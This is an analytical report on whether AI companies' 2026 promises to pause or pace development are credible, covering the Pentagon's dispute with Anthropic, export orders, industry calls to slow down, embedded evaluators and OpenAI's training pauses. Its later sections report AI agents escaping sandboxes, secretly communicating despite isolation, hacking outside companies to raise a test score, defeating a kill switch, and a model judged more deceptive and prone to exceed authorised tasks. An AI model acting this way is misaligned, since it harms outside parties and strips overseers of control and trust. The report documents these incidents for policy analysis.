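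The law in Lin's case defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a system. Lin took this to mean covert acts such as planting malicious code. She reasoned that a supplier that openly insists on certain contract terms is not an adversary. The government had first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude down during an operation. When it emerged that the company could not do this, government lawyers argued instead that it might "poison" a future version. Lin replied that many software suppliers could do that, and that the department tests each new model before using it.

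She also found that officials had skipped required steps. They did not give Anthropic formal notice of their grounds or a chance to rebut them before acting, and they never explained why milder measures would not work. The department's rules call for a risk assessment by its intelligence chief, but Michael wrote this one while negotiating the contract. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for his ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic.

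Lin also noted that Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, because a company can hardly be both essential to national security and a danger to it. Both threats were meant to obtain Claude on the Pentagon's terms, which suggests to a foreign government that officials cared less about which law applied than about getting the product.

The ruling does not force the department to buy from Anthropic or accept its terms, so a company can still lose the government as a customer after winning in court. Lin stressed that the military may choose its own AI suppliers and may end its contracts lawfully.

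### The appeals ruling

The second case, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, went directly to a federal appeals court in Washington, which declined in April to suspend the designation. The judges weighed "the relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during an active conflict (quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The Pentagon reconsidered the designation and upheld it in early June (Miller, 2026, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*).

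On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the government. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion and took seriously the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. The majority thought it reasonable for Hegseth to act on that concern. It also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the designation resulted from Anthropic's refusal to accept contract terms and not from its speech. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) highlights this holding.

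The majority's thinking was already apparent at the May hearing. According to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Katsas worried that an AI model might not work as the government wanted, and Judge Neomi Rao called the technology a "fundamental black box". Trump appointed both judges. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, strongly criticised Hegseth's decision at the hearing and later dissented over whether Anthropic fits the law's definition of a supply-chain risk.

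The two rulings can both stand because they concern different laws, but the judges took opposite views of the same events. Lin thought an angry government was making an example of a critic, while Katsas and Rao thought a department had decided, within its rights, that it could not rely on a product.

If Lin is right about the motive, a company that paused to keep an anti-racing pledge, without criticising the administration, might escape punishment. On the majority's reasoning, the pause itself could be a reason to exclude the company, since a supplier that has promised to stop developing its models under certain conditions is less dependable than one that has not. The company could answer that Katsas was worried about models failing in the middle of an operation, and that models already in service would keep working during a pause. But the military also wants to replace its models with better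 ones, so it would probably prefer a supplier that had made no such promise.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, likewise objects that the ruling widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain (*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026). Frazier faults the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress had described the threats it had in mind (*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, 2026).

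Anthropic has some chance of success. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, points to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings favouring the executive, and expects it to rehear this one. As of November, the court had not decided. Until it does, the designation keeps Claude out of the department's procurement, although Lin's ruling still blocks Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's wider boycott.

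### Nineteen days without Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after releasing its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, Anthropic withdrew both from all its customers in response to a US government order. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that the Commerce Department had used its power over exports to bar access by foreign nationals. The order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad. It did not require a full withdrawal, but Anthropic shut the models off for everyone to be sure of complying.

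Anthropic announced the order, and a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), which called the order unprecedented. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, described it as an escalation in the use of export controls on AI and advised developers to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality. Few online services check this, so an order that applies only to foreigners can cut off Americans too.

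The department relaxed the controls on 30 June, and customers regained access on 1 July. The interruption lasted 19 days, which Fortune (2026) gives as "two weeks" and *Fable's Return and Fallout* as "three weeks". Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that the government had spent the time working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. His use of the researchers' term would interest a foreign analyst because it suggests that a company must convince the US government that a model serves American interests before foreigners may use it.

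The order did not require Anthropic to slow its research, and the company could have kept training new models throughout. The order shows how quickly the US government can interrupt a frontier company's business, including business unrelated to the government.

### Compelling work and blocking sales

To defeat an anti-racing pledge directly, the government would need to make a company build something. Most of its actions against Anthropic in 2026 instead stopped people from buying or using something.

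| Legal tool | What it allows | Use against Anthropic in 2026 | Effect on a company that has paused training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Compelling a company to fill orders for national defence | Hegseth threatened it in February but did not use it | Might force the company to supply existing models; much less clearly to train new ones |
| Procurement law | Excluding a supplier from government systems | Two designations in March, one of which Lin struck down | Takes away revenue |
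| Export controls | Barring foreigners from a product | Order of 12 June, relaxed on 30 June | Takes away revenue, possibly worldwide |

The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president require companies to accept defence orders and fill them ahead of other customers' orders. Claude was a plausible target of such an order because it already existed and only a contract kept the military from the two forbidden uses. If the courts had allowed it, an order could have removed those terms without Anthropic writing any code.

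An order to resume training would be much harder to draft and to enforce. Officials would have to specify a product that nobody had yet made, and the researchers who knew how to make it could resign, or stay and work slowly. The government could count tanks delivered by a deadline, but it could not easily tell whether a disappointing model resulted from bad luck or reluctance. It is unsettled whether the Act would authorize such an order. Since Hegseth chose the designation instead, neither court had to decide even the simpler question of whether he could have forced Anthropic to supply Claude on his terms.

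Blocking a company's sales can make a pause unaffordable, though it cannot force the company to train a model and leaves it with less money for training. Anthropic's 2023 plan for surviving a pause depended on customers keeping the models they already had. The June order took its two newest models away from every customer, and a similar order during a pause would remove much of the income meant to fund it. The threat of such an order may be enough to deter a pause. A company that expects to return to the frontier has to stay solvent in the meantime, which gives officials leverage they would not have over a company that meant to stop for good.

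The government also has the easier option of buying from another company. When it cut Anthropic off, OpenAI took over the work, and Google signed its own agreement for classified networks within about two months. Employees of both companies supported Anthropic in a brief listed in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), but it came too late to affect OpenAI's deal and did not stop Google from signing. If one company paused, the government could respond in the same way, without compelling anybody. But if all the leading companies paused together, it would have nobody else to buy from, and officials would have a much stronger reason to try compulsion. The joint pause in Anthropic's conditional pledge would therefore test the government's legal powers more severely than the company's earlier promise to pause alone, which it gave up in February.

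Export law could also obstruct a joint pause by preventing verification. A Chinese inspector checking that an American company had stopped would need access to its data centres and perhaps its models. The June order barred all foreign nationals from two models, even inside the United States. The Commerce Department could presumably bar an inspector too, though it could also grant an exception. An American company's conditional pledge therefore depends on foreign verification that the company cannot promise without the government's permission.

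### "We can't pause"

Senior US officials resisted when leading figures at the AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026. On 8 September Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). If China were to pull ahead in AI, he added, "then nothing else matters". Five days later Trump played down calls for his administration to slow AI development, saying that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins" (ABC News, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*).

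Bessent and Trump gave different reasons. Bessent's objection rests on a prediction about China, so in principle it would disappear if China verifiably stopped. Anthropic could agree with him on that much, since it also refuses to pause unless others do. Trump's remark leaves less room for a deal. If winning settles everything, whoever is ahead has no reason to accept a pause that could let a rival catch up, even if the rival keeps to the agreement.

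Politicians, like companies, can say things without committing to them, and neither man was announcing a policy. Trump was also due to discuss AI governance with China's leader, Xi Jinping, later that month, so he had not ruled out every kind of cooperation. But a foreign government has reason to take these remarks more seriously than a company's friendly assurances because, by Trager's argument, a statement that may provoke a rival is more believable than one that soothes it. The remarks also fit the administration's June directive against AI companies that limit government use of their technology.

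The government refused to organise a pause, but neither Trump nor Bessent threatened to make a company keep training. A company could still stop a training run without the government's permission. Trump and Bessent did make it less likely that the government would provide the help a lasting pause would need, such as an agreement with China, inspections, and a rule to stop other American companies from taking advantage of the pause.

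### Two inferences for a foreign analyst

An analyst in Beijing could conclude from the Pentagon dispute that Anthropic means what it promises. Anthropic knew on 26 February what it might lose by refusing, and it refused anyway. The refusal is informative because a company that only wanted to look principled could have taken the contract and issued a statement of concern. A memo that Amodei reportedly sent to employees the next day, later obtained by the press, gives some evidence of what Anthropic's leaders said in private. In it, he dismissed the protections in OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon as "safety theater" and wrote that Anthropic had held to its red lines. The author of a company-wide memo knows it may well leak, but it is still better evidence than a press release.

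There are two reasons to discount the refusal. First, Anthropic did not suffer the full consequences, because Lin suspended the measures within a month. Government lawyers pointed out that the company's valuation had risen and that it had not yet lost its federal contracts, though Lin attributed this to her injunction. Second, the principle Anthropic defended does not protect China, so the company could be sincere about its limits and still be dangerous to China. Anthropic would not help the US government watch Americans, but its terms for the military already permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

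The analyst could also conclude that Anthropic's sincerity may not determine what happens. Its refusal kept Claude from being used for two purposes but did not stop the military from looking for another supplier. The refusal also led to a designation that an appeals court has upheld. A Chinese official, whose own government has strong legal powers over its companies, would readily believe that the US government eventually gets what it wants.

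The two conclusions are compatible, and they can cancel out. Take the invented company from the earlier example, with a 0.20 chance of being sincere and a 0.30 chance that its government would let it stop, which makes the chance of an actual stop 0.06. Suppose the company now defies its government at great cost, as half of sincere companies would and a tenth of insincere ones. The chance that it is sincere rises to:

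(0.20 × 0.50) / (0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.10) = 0.10 / 0.18 ≈ 0.56

Suppose also that the government's harsh response persuades the analyst to lower the chance of permission from 0.30 to 0.10. The chance of a stop is then 0.56 × 0.10 ≈ 0.06, the same as before, even though the analyst now thinks far better of the company.

The case for Anthropic's sincerity would be stronger if it kept both restrictions after a final defeat in court, with no injunction limiting its losses, and weaker if it quietly dropped them in a settlement. Refusing to train a more capable model would be even better evidence, because that decision would directly concern racing.

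If the government used the Defense Production Act to order a company to continue training, or kept foreign inspectors out of a company that wanted to admit them, that would almost settle how much an American company is free to promise. If the full appeals court rejected the designation, companies would have more protection from punishment, although the Pentagon could still take its business elsewhere. The most informative event would be a long pause by a leading company that the military depends on. If the US government tolerated the pause while China was catching up, foreign governments would have good reason to believe that American companies are freer to make such promises than they had thought.

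## The September 2026 calls by company leaders to slow down

OpenAI and Anthropic had made their earlier promises separately. In the summer of 2026, people at competing American companies began to call together for slower development, and by September the heads of several companies had joined them. A company's promise to slow down only if its rivals do is more likely to matter once those rivals are making similar offers, so foreign governments had reason to take notice.

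### A petition for the option to slow down

On 28 July, employees of frontier companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the signatories included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Within two days, more than 1,200 people had signed, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The Thai news site RYT9 (2026) reported that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, backed the statement.

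The signatories write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities might grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Society may therefore need "the option to buy time". But each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody yet has the tools to slow frontier AI development as a whole. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but they do not ask anyone to slow down yet.

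Employees risked little by signing the statement, because company leaders supported it. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. By contrast, the Google employees who petitioned over Project Maven in 2018 were opposing their employer. The number of signatures is therefore weak evidence of how much any signatory would give up. The leaders' signatures are more informative, because leaders could direct a company's research.

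John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that the others know it. Companies that would each slow down if the others did may all keep racing because none is sure the others would. A joint statement can reduce that uncertainty without binding anyone. Schulman also wanted the companies to start designing the coordination mechanisms themselves before the government got involved.

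### "An Alien Mind"

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, went further on 6 September in an essay called "An Alien Mind". He writes, in a passage quoted in *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026), that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until shared safety standards exist, and he wants governments to make international coordination a top priority.

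By Crawford and Sobel's logic, this is the kind of unbacked statement a rival should take most seriously, since China would also suffer if an American system escaped control. Pachocki admitted a failing that his own company shared. But he made no commitment, and the words "for much longer" leave room to continue at full speed for a while.

Curi and colleagues report that OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model three days before the essay appeared. Two days after the essay, it revealed that a stronger, unreleased model had proved one of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems. An analyst who trusts conduct over statements would have concluded that OpenAI was still advancing very quickly, although it had paused some training after its AI agents hacked the company Hugging Face in July.

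On 8 September, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving the company rather than contribute to its race with OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Hubinger believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

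Coxon gave up his job, and Hubinger admitted publicly that his employer had no solution to its central problem. Both are harder to do than signing a petition alongside one's chief executive, so they are good evidence that people inside the companies are really afraid. They give little reason to expect the companies to stop, since Coxon complained that the companies were racing despite the danger.

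### Amodei's three steps

Four days later, on 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI capabilities to improve more slowly. In January Amodei had thought any substantial slowdown untenable, and he gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was that the Hugging Face attack had convinced him that a group of agents that was more capable but no better aligned could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within six to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet.

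Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm they have done so. He does not want to halt training. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of later models from the weak ones they had then. He now believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to work on alignment.

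His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order.

| Step | Who has to act | Main obstacle | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Each company by itself | Companies other than Anthropic must volunteer, or governments must require it | Staff of METR, the organisation that tests AI models, work inside Anthropic |
| Coordination among democracies | Competing companies, with government support for some measures | Commercial rivalry and antitrust law | Amodei has outlined principles for legislation |
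| Coordination with authoritarian governments | The US government and China's above all | Distrust, and the difficulty of checking compliance | The White House has taken steps to set up an AI incident hotline with China |

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, admitting embedded evaluators. These are outside inspectors with employee-like access who check whether a company keeps its safety commitments. Amodei compares them to the supervisors some regulators place inside banks, and he calls on governments to require other frontier companies to admit them too.

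In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei notes that some forms of coordination are legally challenging and would need government support. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit output, and a joint promise to train models more slowly could look like one. That promise may be the most useful part of the step, and it would therefore need government support.

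The companies cannot take the third step themselves. Amodei wants democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while taking the problem of verification seriously.

Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*, describes the plan as the first time a laboratory has committed to unilateral measures, though modest ones. That overlooks Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause its own training regardless of what its competitors did. Anthropic's unilateral promise in September 2026 was to let people monitor it, a much weaker commitment than pausing.

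### Chips and a Chinese lead

Amodei shared Bessent's fear of China pulling ahead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his essay, in which he called this a "grave danger for the United States and the world". Amodei expected projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party to take the alignment risks that American companies avoid. He thought that even if they escaped those risks, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard reports that Amodei therefore held that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over these projects.

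Amodei opposes any concession on chips. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published at the end of November, he summarises the third step as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

Amodei hopes for a slowdown of a year or two, which is hard to reconcile with his limit that democracies slow down by no more than their lead. In May, Anthropic had estimated the American lead at several months or more. If the lead were eight months, the other four to 16 months would have to come either from a larger lead, which export controls are meant to produce, or from China's agreement to slow down as well. A Chinese official could fairly conclude that Amodei's plan for slowing AI relies partly on slowing China first.

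Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he objects that Amodei never says what counts as a lead. One country might have the best model at mathematics while the other has more AI in its factories and drones. He also sees a contradiction in warning that AI could escape human control while assuming that China's systems would obey the Chinese state. Amodei partly addresses this, since his sentence allows that China's projects might either fail or succeed in controlling their AI. Like Hendrycks and colleagues, Bauschard warns that China might act before American companies gain a lasting advantage.

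In the November essay Amodei also calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". In June the Anthropic Institute had conditionally offered to slow down or pause. Both statements can be sincere, but together they suggest that Anthropic does not expect to have to decide whether to pause. A foreign government would be wise to count on the offer to slow down and ignore the offer to pause.

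Amodei added in a parenthesis that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He attached no condition about rivals to this promise, although Anthropic had refused in February to commit to stopping alone. But the promise depends entirely on what Anthropic's leaders believe, which outsiders can't observe.

### What the other leaders endorsed

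Altman and Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's first essay on the day it appeared. Altman soon followed with a longer statement, which Kanchwala reported on 14 September in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. "When we talk about 'pacing', we do not mean 'stopping'," Altman wrote. He accepted that pacing means going more slowly than would otherwise be possible, and wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

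Altman disagreed with Amodei about how much the companies can do by themselves. He thought they could start earning the public's confidence without waiting for an antitrust exemption or legislation. As an example, he revealed that OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an explicit argument that the work is safe, before large training runs that it expects to make a model considerably more capable. He argued that earlier safety frameworks had focused too much on the release of finished models. Writing safety cases before training addresses a weakness in companies' earlier safety gestures as signals to a foreign government, which has to worry about models that a company builds and never releases. Altman was vaguer than Amodei about inspection, saying only that OpenAI was "excited by ideas like independent auditors".

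He also did not want any single country or laboratory to accumulate outsized power. A reader in Beijing might welcome this more than Amodei's insistence on an American lead, but would also remember that OpenAI told the White House in 2025 that democratic AI must prevail over the Chinese Communist Party's AI.

The other endorsements were weaker. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, welcomed "deliberate pacing" so that alignment could keep up. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had taken a position before September. In a comment on the July petition, Stephanie Chan, a Google researcher, names him among the leaders who had publicly supported the ability to slow down, which falls short of supporting a slowdown.

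Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed with the calls to slow down. Nvidia sells processors to frontier companies and could lose orders if they trained fewer or smaller models. That gives him a commercial interest in opposing a slowdown, but it doesn't prove that his objections were insincere.

When competing companies all call for a slowdown, a foreign government has more reason to expect a joint one, since each company can see that the others are at least willing to discuss it. But the government can learn less about each company from its statement, because a chief executive who praises a slower pace loses no customers to rivals who are praising it too. An insincere leader could easily join in, and might find it awkward to stay silent.

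Foreign governments have more reason to believe a company that slows its own training than one that only pledges to, because slowing down loses the company some time to its rivals. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing some reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, to improve safety.

### The evaluators inside Anthropic

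Anthropic began to carry out its unilateral promise within a week. On 18 September it announced an agreement with the consulting company Accenture in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). The embedded evaluators would observe models during training, follow the decisions behind them and speak directly to employees. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

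That is a large sum for safety research but only about 0.1% of the $965 billion at which investors had valued Anthropic by June. Quek's experiments suggest that a sunk cost this small, relative to what the sender has at stake, may not make a promise any more credible. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic will pay Accenture even though it concedes that pooled or government funding would be better.

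Anthropic then began giving a METR team employee-like access in October and said that METR would publish its results (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). SecureBio was also working as an evaluator. Anthropic's criteria for independence exclude evaluators who hold its shares. EconoTimes reported that six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices with company equipment and could use its internal tools (*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

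METR may publish its conclusions, but Anthropic decides how much of the confidential evidence the public sees. Headlines emphasised different parts of this arrangement. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasised that Anthropic could not veto the evaluators' conclusions, while EconoTimes emphasised that it could require them to redact sensitive findings.

METR had worked inside Anthropic before. In March, METR (2026) reported several new vulnerabilities discovered in an exercise to attack the company's systems for monitoring AI agents. Anthropic received the full 26-page report, while only some of METR's own staff received a redacted version. The October terms give the public much more than that.

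The first results appeared on 5 November in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed an early warning threshold. Its willingness to disagree publicly on this point with the company that had given it access suggests that it was not only trying to please Anthropic.

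The companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had negotiated the right to disclose this redaction. Anthropic said it intended to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

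METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate seen between March 2024 and October 2025. It estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for most of the acceleration. One test for Anthropic's commitments to delay is whether automation has doubled the pace of progress. If AI accounts for 60% of the extra speed, progress without AI would be 1.4 times the old rate, so AI would have multiplied the pace by about 1.4 (2 divided by 1.4), well short of a doubling. If AI accounts for all of the extra speed, it would have doubled the pace. An outsider could hardly have begun this calculation without METR's figures, but they cover only some tasks and do not settle whether Anthropic's models meet the test.

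A British parliamentary committee then asked to see the rest. On 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to provide the unredacted report or the omitted information and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". If Anthropic will not show the evidence to the parliament of an American ally, it is very unlikely to show it to Beijing. Disclosure would also carry a risk, because the details that would let a rival check how fast Anthropic is moving could help the rival catch up.

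### How much inspection proves

*Decoding Intentions* classes sustained verification as an installment cost. Verification also meets Kydd's test for a useful reassurance, because admitting inspectors is riskier for a company that is breaking its promises than for one that is keeping them. Redactions reduce this difference in risk, since a dishonest company has less to fear from an inspector who cannot publish the evidence, but some difference remains as long as the inspector can publish a damning conclusion.

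Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR cannot act as a bank supervisor does because it is too small, some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. After Gyges wrote, METR published its disagreement with Anthropic, which counts against the charge that METR is too close to the company to criticise it. Anthropic can still revoke METR's authority, but even a revocable arrangement has some use for a foreign government. If Anthropic suddenly expelled its evaluators, everyone would notice, and a rival would have a warning it would otherwise lack.

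Cotra argues that it is premature to discuss verifying pacing commitments because there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems would try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests. An honest inspector with complete access could therefore report that a company had followed its safety rules without knowing whether the rules worked. The problem matters less for a promise to train more slowly, which an inspector could check by measuring computing power and counting training runs. But Amodei defines pacing as taking adequate time to make models safe, and nobody can yet measure how much time is adequate.

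Other companies have accepted a looser version of inspection. On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The signatories promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but this need not mean giving them employee-like access. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to give the agreement legal force. Until it does, the accord resembles the voluntary commitments of 2023, where companies did best on the least demanding promises.

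### Self-interest and lobbying

Critics attacked Amodei's proposal from two sides. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, had begun to make a profit and was preparing to go public. A common speed limit would suit such a company by making it harder to overtake. Karpf shares Amodei's worry about a race to the bottom, but thinks an industry should not be allowed to regulate itself. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, objected that the plan would help China. The criticisms are compatible, since a slowdown confined to American companies could protect Anthropic from OpenAI while letting China gain on both.

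Amodei gave Karpf's side some support by writing that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". If Anthropic would give up neither by pacing, its willingness to pace shows little about its motives. In Anthropic's defence, a limit on recursive self-improvement would first bind the companies furthest along in automating their research, and Anthropic is one of them. Amodei also writes that the company has supported regulation for years despite accusations of hype and attempted regulatory capture. A policy that serves a company's interests can also be right. China's government needs Anthropic's reasons for slowing down to last, whether or not they are selfless, and commercial reasons would last only as long as Anthropic stayed ahead.

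Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, raised a different suspicion, writing that technology companies have a long history of "messaging one thing" while paying lobbyists and trade associations to do the opposite. The charge is serious for foreign observers because lobbyists target the officials who decide whether a slowdown happens. Altman wrote in his September statement on pacing that OpenAI would welcome a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, but the statement does not show what OpenAI's lobbyists were asking for.

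Amodei was more specific in November, when he proposed a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and control the pace of frontier AI development. Such a law would constrain Anthropic far more than its own safety policy, which the company can rewrite. But a company risks little by supporting a law that has no prospect of passing, and the Trump administration has largely resisted binding rules on AI. Anthropic's support would be much better evidence if its lobbyists were still working for a bill with those speed limits when it was close to passing.

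## OpenAI's training pauses and its proposal for shared limits

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI twice stopped training some of its most capable models, without any agreement with its competitors. Both times, it had just lost control of its own AI agents. A foreign government that distrusts promises could look at how and why a company has held back.

### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July it reported that a system of autonomous AI agents had broken in and taken tens of thousands of actions over a weekend. It didn't know whose model the agents used. On 21 July, OpenAI said that its own models had escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment for testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

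OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, and the agents broke into at least two outside companies to get a better score. METR (2026) investigated with data from OpenAI and found that about 1,200 agents had worked out how to communicate, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an unreleased research model carried out most of it. OpenAI also found evidence that its training may have unintentionally reinforced some of the behaviour, because agents in one training run had increasingly learned to exploit weaknesses in their surroundings.

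### The summer pause

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes several measures in response to the breach, though news reports often describe a single pause. Immediately after the breach, the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case what could safely restart. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI did not give dates for this pause, but it was over by 18 August, and Axios reported that Altman was already speaking of a training pause around the end of July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, specifies that the pause covered only some aspects of training.

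OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August. The company wanted more evidence of alignment from smaller runs first, and gave no start date for the large one.

OpenAI also slowed its upcoming model Astra, which had played no part in the Hugging Face breach. On 7 August it concluded that Astra might have "Critical" hacking abilities, the highest danger level in its safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no frontier company had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns. On 18 August many Astra workloads were still paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems. The company released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the delay.

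Anthropic did not follow. On 14 August it argued in a 186-page report that its most capable models required no pause as long as it kept to the safeguards it described, according to Axios. OpenAI had therefore stopped some of its training for two weeks while its closest competitor carried on, something Anthropic had refused in February to promise it would do.

### The September pause and the shelved model

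TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that an internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment on 20 September and that OpenAI's kill switch failed. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer. Within hours it announced that it had paused training of its latest models. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) presents the pause alongside the government incidents, but OpenAI's incident report links it to the escape. OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to have to pause again as AI develops.

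OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. By then it had cut off internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their own environments, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed. The pause lasted about six days counting from the announcement, or 11 counting from the day of the escape.

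During the pause, OpenAI also dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, according to a Wall Street Journal report. Reuters relayed the report on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

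OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), it reported that the new model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. By that measure, OpenAI had refused to sell a model less aligned than its existing one, but had not waited for one that was much more aligned.

| What OpenAI held back | When it began | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
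| Research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | Immediately after the July breach | OpenAI restored them case by case |
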